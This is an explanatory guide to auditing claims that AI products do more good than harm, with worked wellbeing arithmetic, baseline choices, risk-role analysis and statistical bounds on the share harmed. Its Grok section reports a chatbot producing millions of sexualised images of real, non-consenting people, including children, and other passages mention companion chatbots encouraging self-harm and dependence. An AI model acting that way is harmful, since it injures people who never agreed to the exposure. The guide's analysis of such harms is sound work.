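# AI products that benefit some groups and harm others: how to audit a claim of net benefit

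## Net-benefit claims and the people an average leaves out

A net-benefit claim is the claim that a government should allow a product, or a company should release it, because its total benefits exceed its total harms. Officials have long made such claims about roads, medicines and consumer goods, and they are now common in disputes over artificial intelligence (AI). A typical case is the companion chatbot, which can meet social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It may comfort lonely adults but harm some of the teenagers who also use it.

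The beneficiary group is everyone who is better off with the product than without it, which here means the adults who feel less alone. The harmed group is everyone who is worse off with it, whether or not they use it. That would include the teenagers it harmed, and also a sister who never opened the app but sees less of her brother because of it.

Evidence on AI companion products is mixed. In their review, the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted that some services report tens of millions of active users. They found that these products might help with loneliness and depression, but they also listed emotional dependence, the reinforcement of harmful beliefs and reported cases of self-harm. They thought the risks probably vary by user group, use and software design, and that researchers had done little work on them. If so, a single net-benefit figure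 for all users is of little use to a regulator.

### Why governments and companies argue from totals

Almost any rule about a useful product, including a ban, leaves somebody worse off. The standard way to decide whether a rule is still justified is to compare its total benefits and harms. In the United States, Executive Order 12866 of 1993 told federal agencies to choose the regulatory approach with the greatest net benefits, unless a statute requires something else. *Circular A-4* (2023), guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, repeats the instruction and lists "distributive impacts" and "equity" among the things that count. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), a White House executive order, directed the office to revoke that version, and in February 2025 the office reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.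 The 2003 text has two paragraphs on distribution.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) makes a similar comparison when it decides whether a business practice is unfair. According to *The FTC Is Regulating AI* (2023), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. This wording does not require the benefits to reach the consumers who are injured. Mufarrige, an FTC official, defended the weighing in a speech, arguing that an agency does more for consumers' welfare when it understands the costs and benefits of an action.

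A company facing an unfairness charge therefore has good reason to make a net-benefit claim, and sometimes an official makes the claim first. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could draft customer reviews, and two commissioners dissented. One of them, Holyoak, objected that the majority had not weighed Rytr's benefits to consumers or competition, and that there was no evidence that users had posted any of the drafts, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's note *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*.

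The debate over children and chatbots raises the same issue. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose thinks many of them copy measures that failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, so that children keep the tools that help them. The implied net-benefit claim is that cutting children off from chatbots would do them more harm than good. An auditor would want to know which children benefit, and whether they are the same children who are at risk.

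British guidance goes further in asking for that kind of detail. *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's manual for judging public spending and regulation, tells officials to subtract the total costs to society from the total benefits, both in discounted pounds, to get net present social value. It adds that a single summary figure is not enough for a judgement, and that officials should work out the benefits and costs for each group where a proposal has significant distributional effects. The economist Blomquist makes the same point in *Advice on Guidance*, his peer review of the draft American circular. He writes that benefit–cost analysis mainly assesses efficiency, and that adding net benefits by group lets decision-makers weigh both efficiency and distribution.

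### An invented companion app

In an invented example, a companion app has 1,000,000 users, of whom 900,000 are adults and 100,000 are minors. Each adult gains 0.1 points of life satisfaction for a year, on a scale of 0 to 10, compared with having no such app. Among the minors, 5,000 lose 2 points for a year and the other 95,000 notice no difference.

Adding up benefits and harms requires a common unit. One such unit is the wellbeing-year, which British officials call a WELLBY. It equals one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year.

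| Group | People | Change for each person | Wellbeing-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 900,000 | +0.1 | +90,000 |
| Minors who lose | 5,000 | −2 | −10,000 |
| Other minors | 95,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | +0.08 on average | +80,000 |

The app's total is +80,000 wellbeing-years, and a company could truthfully announce that the average user gains 0.08 points. But no user gains that amount. Every adult gains 0.1, most minors gain nothing, and 5,000 minors lose 2 points each, which is 25 times the average gain. A different app that gave each of its million users exactly 0.08 points would have the same total and average without hurting anyone.

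HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) puts the effect of going from a job to unemployment at −0.46 points, so each of the 5,000 minors loses more than four times as much as a person who loses a job. The guidance also associates a move from moderate to mild loneliness with +0.7 points, though it calls the causal evidence unclear. An adult on the invented app gains a seventh as much, which is small but not unrealistic for a product that people use to pass an evening.

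A distributional blind spot is a harm to one group that a total or an average conceals. In the invented app, an average of +0.08 conceals a loss of 10,000 wellbeing-years among 5,000 minors. The Green Book asks officials to calculate switching values, the point at which a change in one assumption reverses the conclusion. With everything else the same, the app's total would not fall to zero until 45,000 of its 100,000 minors lost 2 points each.

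Splitting the users by age helps, but it is not enough. Minors lose 0.1 points on average, but no individual minor loses that amount, because 95% of them are fine and 5% are in serious trouble. Someone who saw only the two age averages, +0.1 and −0.1, might think that all the young users were slightly harmed.

The usual way of measuring wellbeing-years makes this mistake easy. As OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* explains, analysts take life-satisfaction scores from the target population before and after a change and use the mean. Adding up the changes also assumes that every individual and every point on the scale counts equally. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) attributes this assumption to classical utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. A rise from 3 to 4 is then worth as much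 as a rise from 7 to 8, and a point lost by one person cancels a point gained by another. If harm to people who are already badly off counts for more, the app's total shrinks.

### Better for everyone, or better on balance

All the figures in the table depend on the baseline, the situation the product is compared with, such as no product, a restricted version or what people would use instead. The Green Book calls its own default "business as usual", the outcome if current arrangements continue, and requires officials to keep it among the options to the end. For the invented app, the baseline has been no app at all. Suppose instead that the realistic alternative is an adults-only version, with an age check that works perfectly and costs nothing. That version yields +90,000 wellbeing-years. Compared with it, the full app has a net benefit of −10,000, because the only difference is that the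 full app includes minors. A company that wants a good number will prefer the first comparison, so an auditor should ask why it is the right one.

A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. By the invented figures, launching the adults-only version where there was no app before would be a Pareto improvement, because 900,000 people gain and nobody loses. Launching the full app would not be, since harm to even one minor disqualifies it. A real product with a million users nearly always leaves somebody worse off, so a regulator who insisted on Pareto improvements would approve very little.

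Economists therefore often use the Kaldor–Hicks test instead. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do so. The invented app passes easily. HM Treasury's wellbeing guidance values one wellbeing-year at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. At that rate, each adult gains £1,300 and each harmed minor loses £26,000, so the 5,000 losses total £130 million. If every adult paid about £144, each harmed minor could receive £26,000 and each adult would still be more than £1,150 better off.

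One might doubt that £13,000 a point still makes sense for a loss as large as 2 points. HM Treasury has the same doubt about changes above roughly half a point, since extra money does less for a person the more of it they get, and it suggests a check with this formula:

CS = M × [1 − exp(−ΔLS / 1.96)]

CS, the compensating surplus, is the sum that would leave a person as well off as before the change. M is average net annual personal income, ΔLS is the change in life satisfaction, and 1.96 is an estimate of how strongly income affects life satisfaction. For an adult's gain of 0.1 points, the formula gives about 0.05 M, the amount the adult could give up without being worse off than before. For a loss of 2 points, it gives about −1.77 M, so a harmed minor would need 1.77 years of average income. The method fits minors less well because few have an income. Across the whole app, the winners'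 gains are now worth about five times what the losers would need, down from nine times at the flat rate, so the app still passes.

The Kaldor–Hicks test doesn't require the people who gain to compensate the people who lose. After an app passes, the adults are still 0.1 points better off and the 5,000 minors are still 2 points worse off. A net-benefit claim that rests on the test establishes only that the gains are large enough to compensate for the losses.

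### Three ways the groups come apart

In the invented app, some users gain and others lose. Coding assistants may show a milder version of this split. Bengio and colleagues cite large workplace experiments in which developers with AI code completion finished 26% more tasks, with bigger gains for the less experienced. They also cite a small study in which 16 experienced developers, working on large projects they knew well, took 19% longer with AI tools. The comparison is loose because these were separate studies and the tools have improved a great deal since. Still, a firm that averaged results across novices and veterans could have recorded a modest gain without noticing that some staff were working more slowly.

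A product can also help its users while harming people who never use it. If Rytr's customers had posted false reviews, they would have saved themselves some writing and misled the shoppers who believed the reviews. Employment is a larger example. Bengio and colleagues report productivity gains among people who use AI in law, customer service and software. They also report studies that found employment fell in occupations where AI can do novices' tasks or replace skills such as translation, and one study suggesting a decline for young workers in jobs with heavy AI use. Several studies up to October 2025 found no discernible effect on overall employment or wages. A translator who has lost her clients may never have used a chatbot, in which case even a careful survey of chatbot users would miss her.

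The invented app's +80,000 also covers only users. If each user had one friend or relative outside the app who lost 0.08 points for a year from seeing less of the user, those losses would cancel the whole net benefit.

A product may benefit its present users but harm people later. Coding assistants, for example, can leave behind what programmers call technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now but make the software more expensive to maintain. One developer finishes early, and a colleague who inherits the code two years later has to deal with the shortcuts. Today's users may also be harmed later. Suppose the adults' gain ends after one year but the 5,000 minors stay 2 points down. The minors lose 10,000 wellbeing-years annually, which cancels the adults' gain of 90,000 after nine years. Discounting future wellbeing at 1.5% a year, as HM Treasury does, only delays this to the tenth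 year. A study that followed the app's users for twelve months would have shown a clear net benefit.

The three can overlap in a single product, and a harm that falls on outsiders several years from now is the easiest to miss. Still, finding every group is easier than answering the moral question of whether 900,000 small gains can justify 5,000 large losses, since many moral philosophers deny that gains and losses to different people simply add up. An auditor can only address that question properly after establishing what the claim is, who stands to gain or lose from the product, and how much it affects each of them.

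## Stating the claim and listing who gains, who is at risk and who decides

Companies and officials rarely state a net-benefit claim in a form that anyone could check. "Our app does more good than harm" could be true for the app's users but not their families, or for a month but not a year. So before looking at any evidence, an auditor should rewrite the claim to specify whose welfare it covers, what the product is compared with, what period it covers, and how welfare is measured.

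For the invented companion app, a checkable version might read, "Over the twelve months after launch, the app's 1,000,000 users will together have more wellbeing-years than they would have had with no such app, as measured by their own life-satisfaction scores." That is true by the invented figures. This wording also makes it easier to see that the claim covers only users and only twelve months, and that "together" allows for the 5,000 minors who lose wellbeing. Adding "and no group of users will be worse off" would make the claim much stronger, but false because of those minors.

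Real claims take more work. Two prominent arguments for wider access to chatbots date from the same month, October 2025.

### Altman on adults and ChatGPT

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that the company would loosen the restrictions on ChatGPT. He wrote that OpenAI had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users with mental health issues, which had made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many others, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Pushes Back on Moral Policing as ChatGPT Prepares Adult Mode*. He said OpenAI had now mitigated the mental health problems, and he promised erotica for verified adults from December, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* reported. OpenAI was under scrutiny at the time for ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Sam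 Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*. After a backlash, Altman added that the new freedoms would not "apply across the board" and that OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from others, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* (2025).

Altman named a group that a restriction had made worse off, which people arguing for safety measures often don't do. Stated so that it can be checked, his claim is that adults without mental health problems will be better off than they were under the restrictions of early October 2025, while minors and users in crisis will be no worse off. This is close to claiming a Pareto improvement, since nobody is supposed to lose. The claim therefore depends on OpenAI's ability to tell the groups apart.

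OpenAI's age system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, at a time when 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. If that rate held for all of them, about 12 million minors a week would have counted as adults. The company's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed Adult Mode, and OpenAI put it on hold indefinitely. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that were a higher priority for more users, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reported. In September 2026 there was still no launch date, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

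Altman also made an argument that welfare figures could not settle. He wrote that OpenAI was not "the world's moral police" and compared its plan to the age limits on R-rated films. Perhaps adults have a right to read erotica whether or not it benefits them. That is a respectable position, but an auditor should record it separately so that nobody uses it to support a welfare claim that lacks evidence.

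### Newsom on minors and companion chatbots

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made his argument in a message vetoing AB 1064, a bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The bill would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of certain behaviours. Those listed in California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025) include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, offering therapy without a professional's supervision, engaging in sexually explicit talk, and prioritising validation of a child's beliefs over accuracy or the child's safety.

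Newsom called such interactions "abhorrent". He had recently signed a milder law, SB 243, which requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. But he thought AB 1064 was so broad that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He also thought adolescents have to learn to deal with AI because it will be everywhere when they grow up.

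Restated, Newsom's claim is that Californians under 18 will be better off with SB 243 alone than with both SB 243 and AB 1064, because the experience they would lose without chatbots outweighs the harm the bill would prevent. He didn't estimate how much a teenager learns from a chatbot, or how likely the ban was. On the harm, he mentioned "a handful of disturbing instances". In the same document, the bill's supporters say roughly a third of teenage users have had negative experiences with AI companions, though that figure includes mere discomfort.

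The main question is how likely a ban is. The coalition that opposed the bill, led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had a decent reason to expect one. A chatbot that gives weight-loss tips may help most teenagers but encourage disordered eating in one who has an eating disorder, and the company cannot know which of them is asking. Any system that talks freely would struggle to pass a test of what it is "foreseeably capable" of.

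However, the bill covered only chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship by doing three things together: remembering the user to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. On a plain reading, a company could have switched off the unprompted questions for teenagers and kept the rest. Opponents read the definition more widely, and a court might have agreed. Still, Newsom did not discuss the possibility of teenagers losing a simulated friend but keeping a homework helper. After the veto it was unclear what changes would satisfy him, and his office had not replied when Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) went to press. By April 2026 legislators were considering two successor bills, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026).

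| | Altman | Newsom |
|---|---|---|
| Whose welfare | Adult users, with minors and users in crisis kept apart | Californians under 18, as a single group |
| Compared with what | ChatGPT under its existing restrictions | A total ban for minors |
| Over what period | Not stated | Not stated, though the benefit comes in adulthood |
| Measured how | Usefulness and enjoyment, without figures | Learning to use AI safely, without figures |
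| Who is missing | Minors whom OpenAI mistakes for adults; users' families | Minors whom AB 1064 would have protected without a ban |

### A wrong baseline hides losers on either side

The choice of baseline often determines who is counted in a claim of net benefit. Newsom compared the law he preferred with the worst outcome the vetoed bill might have caused. If he had compared it with a safer chatbot for minors, the teenagers hurt by ordinary chatbots would have counted as losers from his veto.

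Suppose the invented app has been on sale for a year and a regulator is considering withdrawing it. The relevant comparison is between the next year with the app and the next year without it. Withdrawal would lose 900,000 adults 0.1 points each, or 90,000 wellbeing-years in total, and would spare 5,000 minors a total loss of 10,000. The regulator would overlook the adults' loss if its baseline were a world that never had the app, because withdrawal would then seem only to restore that world. The company could make the same mistake in its own favour by taking the app's continued sale as the baseline. Continuing to sell the app would then count as no change, and the harm to the minors would be left out.

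People also find substitutes. Suppose the company switches to an adults-only version, and 2,000 of the 5,000 minors move to a rival app that lowers their wellbeing by the same 2 points. The restriction then prevents a loss of 6,000 wellbeing-years instead of 10,000. A regulator who assumed that no minors would switch to a rival would overstate the benefit by two thirds. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so it is sensible to calculate the result against several baselines and see which groups change from winners to losers.

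*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses two baselines, a world without the AI companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. It counts people as harmed if they are worse off overall than they would have been in at least one of these worlds. The second baseline catches design faults in a product that is better than nothing. The paper's example is a companion that jealously discourages its user from seeing other people, when a better design would not.

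But Knox and colleagues state that they do not weigh harms against benefits to other people, and that they do not count a failure to benefit as a harm. Their catalogue therefore leaves out an adult who would have gained 0.1 points from an app that a regulator keeps off the market. That is a fair choice for a catalogue of hazards, and the article discusses possible benefits separately. Knox and colleagues also say that most of their causal claims are hypotheses. Reading the catalogue as a case for a ban would be a mistake, as would reading Altman's announcement as a safety assessment.

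### Three roles and seven questions

An auditor who has a clear claim and a baseline still needs to list the people involved. The three-party model, a tool from the ethics of risk, sorts them into the risk-exposed, the beneficiaries and the decision-makers. One person can hold all three roles, as when someone climbs a cliff alone for pleasure, and few people would object to that. Problems usually arise when different people hold the roles. The model has seven questions for finding these problems. The questions are easier to follow with the answers for the invented app beside them.

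1. How far do the people at risk benefit from the exposure? The 5,000 minors may enjoy the conversations, but on balance each of them loses 2 points.
2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? The adults get all the gains and the minors bear all the losses, which at least needs defending.
3. Could compensation or redistribution make it less unfair? On paper, £144 from each adult would cover the losses. In practice nobody knows which minors to pay.
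4. How far do the people at risk decide on the exposure themselves? A 14-year-old who taps "accept" has decided something, though not much.
5. Do they have all the relevant information about the risk? They do not if the company has noticed that one young user in twenty does badly and has kept quiet.
6. Are there people at risk whom nobody can inform or include? A user's sister is easy to inform once somebody thinks of her. Small children and people who are not yet born are harder.
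7. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? The company does, through subscriptions.

Each question is about the relationship between two of the three roles. Questions 1 to 3 cover the people exposed to risk and the beneficiaries, 4 to 6 cover those people and the decision-makers, and 7 covers the decision-makers and the beneficiaries. The questions have no scoring system, and two honest auditors could answer the one about fairness differently.

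*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sets out a three-step method based on the same roles. The auditor first identifies the people concerned and gives each of them one or more roles. The second step classifies these roles more finely to find ethically problematic combinations, such as bearing a risk without any benefit or any say. In the third step, the auditor asks of those combinations whether each exposed person's own benefit outweighs their own risk, how the risks and benefits are distributed, what rights people have and who holds power over whom. This step also considers subsidiary roles, such as those of experts and journalists. Hansson intends the method to supplement an ordinary risk analysis, which deals with how probable and how severe the bad outcomes are.

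For a companion app, the first two steps might produce this table:

| Person | At risk of | Gains | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult subscriber | Dependence, less time with other people | Company in the evening | Whether to subscribe and when to stop |
| Teenage user | Serious harm, for a minority | Amusement, perhaps some comfort | Whether to open the app, often without knowing the risk |
| Parent | Conflict at home, in the worst case a child's death | Perhaps a happier child | Rules about the phone, if the parent knows of the app |
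| Partner | Loss of time and attention | Perhaps a less lonely partner | Nothing |
| Company | Lawsuits, fines, a damaged reputation | Subscriptions and data | Design, age limits, what to measure |
| Regulator | Blame for a bad decision | Nothing directly | Whether the app may be sold, and on what terms |

The partner is in the worst position, bearing a risk without making any of the decisions. The company is in the most comfortable position, because it makes most of the decisions and risks only money. A regulator who wants to avoid blame may be too quick to restrict an app, since the news covers harmed teenagers but not adults who stay lonely because an app never launched.

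### Grok and the people in the pictures

Unlike the partner, the people harmed through Grok were strangers to the users. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, people on X began telling Grok to alter photographs that others had posted, typically by replacing a woman's clothes with a bikini, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

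Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

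The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that 65% of all the images, or about 3 million, were sexualised. Its count included men and children and treated swimwear and underwear as sexualised, so a higher figure is unsurprising. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children comes from 101 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and any number in that range is horrifying.

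Both counts depend on what an image showed, not on whether the person in it had agreed, and some users will have asked for pictures of themselves. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, gives better evidence of who requested images of whom. In 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok, the person replying was not the author of the original post. These replies include ordinary questions to Grok, so the figure is slightly weaker evidence than it appears. Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images requested by about 8,500 users. Only 6% showed public figures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. Fewer than a third of the requesters had a profile picture showing a face, and 83% of those appeared to be men.

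Some of the victims had used Grok themselves. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted a photo and asked Grok for something innocent, such as a picture of themselves as a ballerina, after which strangers had Grok sexualise it. But people who had never used Grok could also end up in its pictures if a photo of them was on X.

The answers to the seven questions are bleak here. The people depicted gained nothing, did not choose the exposure, and often had no warning. The users who made the requests got their pictures, and X got traffic. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images. A survey of Grok's users could have found that they were very satisfied.

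X's own risk assessments had the same gap. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. The reports treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age assurance and minors' access to the platform. That approach might protect a child with an account, but it does not protect a child whose picture an adult has posted. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

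Conger and colleagues give some reason to doubt a possible defence of Grok, that it should be compared with a world where people use the undressing tools that already existed. One of the largest forums for fake images of real people had 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced more than forty times as many sexualised images of women in nine days, though the comparison is loose because videos take more work than images. Grok can also be compared with a more responsible design, because X eventually introduced one. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and the following week it stopped Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothes. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Most of the harm on X was therefore avoidable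 without withdrawing Grok, although Grok's app and website could still produce far more explicit material.

By then several governments had intervened. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. In February the British prime minister announced that technology companies would have to remove abusive images within 48 hours or risk losing access to the country, according to *X marks the spot* by the law firm Macfarlanes.

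The European Union went further and changed who decides, giving the people depicted a veto, at least in law. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). But the ban refers to "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities", which may not cover the many Grok images that showed women in bikinis.

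## Measuring effects group by group

After listing the people a product may affect, an auditor needs to find out what it does to them. The best tool is usually a randomised trial, in which researchers decide by lot who gets the product and who goes without, and compare the two sets of people. Choosing by lot makes the two sets alike on average in every other way, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce comes from the product. That difference is the product's average effect.

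Even a perfect trial with a million participants can only set limits on the fraction harmed, which is the share of people who do worse with the product than they would have done without it. To know whether a companion app harmed one user, a researcher would have to see how she fared over the same months both with the app and without it, which is impossible. Comparing her before and after doesn't solve this, because she might have changed anyway.

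### Limits on the fraction harmed

Suppose a trial measures whether people are doing well after a year, and 60% do well without the product and 70% with it. Each person would do well either way, do badly either way, do well only with the product, or do well only without it. Very different mixtures of these four kinds of people would produce the same results.

| Kind of person | Without the product | With the product | Share if harm is lowest | Share if harm is highest |
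|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does well either way | Well | Well | 60% | 30% |
| Helped | Badly | Well | 10% | 40% |
| Harmed | Well | Badly | 0% | 30% |
| Does badly either way | Badly | Badly | 30% | 0% |

Everyone the product harms does badly with it, and only 30% of people do badly with it, so the fraction harmed cannot exceed 30%. It can be as low as zero, because a product that helps 10% of people and hurts nobody fits the figures too. If p₀ is the share doing well without the product and p₁ the share doing well with it, the limits are:

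max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

A bigger trial would not narrow this range. Online companies face the same problem when they show two versions of a page to different users. Kallus points out in *What's the Harm?* (2022) that if half of the users shown each version click, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half of the users and put off the other half.

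Kallus also worked out the narrowest limits the data allow when researchers know something about each participant, such as age. The auditor applies the formula separately to each group of people with the same recorded characteristics, then averages the results across all participants. Suppose that 80% of the participants above are adults, of whom 70% do well without the product and 85% with it. The other 20% are minors, of whom 20% do well without it and 10% with it. The overall figures are still 60% and 70%, but the product must have harmed between 10% and 20% of the minors and at most 15% of the adults. The overall range shrinks from 0–30% to 2–16%. Dividing people more finely never widens the limits, as Liang and Wu (2025) show in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*.

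Kallus tried the method on an experiment in France with unemployed people who received counselling from either a private or a public provider. Slightly more people found work within six months with the public provider. Without background information on the participants, the lower limit on the share of people harmed by switching from private to public was zero. With that information, the limit rose above zero, so the switch would have left some people out of work who would otherwise have found a job, though the method could not identify them.

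In 2010 the economists Fan and Park published limits on the share of people harmed when the outcome is a score, such as life satisfaction, rather than a yes or no. To find the lower limit, an auditor takes each score and compares the share of people at or below it with and without the product. If the share at some score is 3 percentage points higher with the product, the product must have harmed at least 3% of people. The largest such increase at any score is the lower limit.

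Comparing the share of minors at or below a given score with and without the app can uncover a harm that an average conceals, such as the 2-point loss among 5% of the invented app's minors. Suppose that 60% of all minors, and 60% of the harmed minors, would score 7 or 8 without the app. The loss moves that 60% of the harmed minors to 6 or below, so the share of all minors at 6 or below rises by 3 percentage points. With enough data, an auditor could prove that the app harmed at least 3% of minors.

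The upper limit on the share of people who benefit is often too high to be useful. In a study of pawnshop loans, *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), the same method showed only that between 28% and 96% of borrowers gained. One of the original limits can also be wrong for outcomes that come in steps, such as survey scores, according to *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025). For these outcomes, an auditor should use the corrected formula in Zhang and Richardson's *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024).

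### What people choose for themselves

Records of what people freely choose can narrow the range further. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) imagine a drug trial in which 49% of both men and women survive with the drug and 21% survive without it. Based on the trial alone, the drug might kill anywhere from 0% to 21% of each sex. They then add a survey of patients who chose for themselves. In both sexes, 70% took the drug, and 70% of those who didn't take it survived. Among those who took it, 70% of the men survived but only 27% of the women.

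The trial found that 21% of men survive without the drug. Men who avoided it and survived make up the whole 21%, so every man who chose it would have died without it. Similarly, 49% of men survive on the drug, and men who chose it and survived make up the whole 49%, so every man who avoided it would have died on it. The drug would therefore kill the 21% of men who avoided it and survived, if they took it. It would harm no women. Women who chose the drug and survived are only 19% of all women, so the other 30% who survive on it must be the women who avoided it.

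A chatbot company's records of who uses the product by choice are similar to this survey. For the method to work, the records must cover the same outcome in the same population as the trial. People must also respond in a study as they would outside one, which Mueller and Pearl admit clinicians rarely assume.

Their numbers are also unusually convenient. When Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, combined the same trial with a less tidy survey, the range for the fraction harmed only shrank from 0–21% to 0–16%. Assuming that the drug lowers no one's chance of recovery narrowed it to 0–11.5%, since the drug could still harm some people by chance. Assuming that the drug never harms anyone brings the fraction to zero, but an auditor is trying to find out whether it does.

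An audit often doesn't need the exact fraction of people harmed. Suppose a regulator counts each person harmed as heavily as three people helped. Watson and Beckers show that the drug then passes if the fraction harmed is below half the average benefit, or 14%. An upper limit of 11.5% is therefore enough to show that the drug passes, but one of 16% is not. The product with the 60% and 70% results would need a fraction harmed below 5%, so a range of 2–16% is too wide to show whether it passes.

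Statisticians disagree about whether to base decisions on the fraction harmed. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, object that nobody can observe a treatment's effect on an individual, even afterward, and would base decisions on average results instead. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, add that where the outcome is death, giving individual harm extra weight will generally lead to more deaths. These are serious objections to using the fraction harmed as a rule for approving products, but weaker objections to using it as a warning, since a high upper limit is a good reason to look for a harmed group.

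### Too few people, or too many groups

The most direct method is subgroup analysis, which splits a trial's participants into groups, for example by age, and estimates the average effect in each. It fails if the groups are too small. A trial with just enough people to detect an overall effect needs about four times as many to detect a difference of that size between the effects in two halves. This is because each half's estimate has twice the variance of the whole trial's, and comparing the halves adds their variances.

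Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games for three weeks. They tested whether psychologically vulnerable people reported a greater social impact from the chatbot, and found no significant difference (p = 0.40). But only 78 people in the chatbot group finished. If they were split evenly by vulnerability, each half had 39 people, and the difference between the halves would have to be at least about 0.6 standard deviations for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

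Real effects may be much smaller. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either a day or two weeks. The two-week break reduced loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations more than the one-day break. In the invented app, the average minor loses 0.1 points. If minors' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a simple trial would need more than 12,000 minors for an 80% chance of detecting that loss.

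The opposite mistake is to test too many groups. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests on a product that affects nobody, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) studied what 13 open language models assume about invented Indian people. It covered 738 groups, each combining two characteristics such as caste and class. At the 5% level, that many tests would produce about 37 false alarms by chance.

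The researchers therefore designed a stricter test, meant to keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%. It checked whether two characteristics together had an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects, and on average it flagged 3% of the groups. The main sample was too small to show a combined effect of caste and class, but when the researchers generated matched, invented people who differed only in identity, the effect appeared in 12 of the 13 models. An auditor of a companion app can't enlarge a sample this way, because the audit has to measure effects on real teenagers.

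Rahul and colleagues also criticise the usual test, which flags a combination of characteristics if people with both fare worse than people with either one alone. In data they had built without any interaction between characteristics, the test flagged about 66 groups each time. It was wrong about the cause, because two separate biases can add up to the same result. People affected by both biases are still worse off, so an auditor looking for harm shouldn't dismiss these groups.

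### Naming groups in advance or searching for them

The usual protection against false alarms is to name the groups before seeing the results. The groups should also be based on data from before the trial, since a product may turn people into heavy users. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a customer-service experiment at Alibaba in which researchers sorted staff into five bands by their performance before they had an AI assistant. The assistant cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 10.9% in the middle band and 3.9% in the top one.

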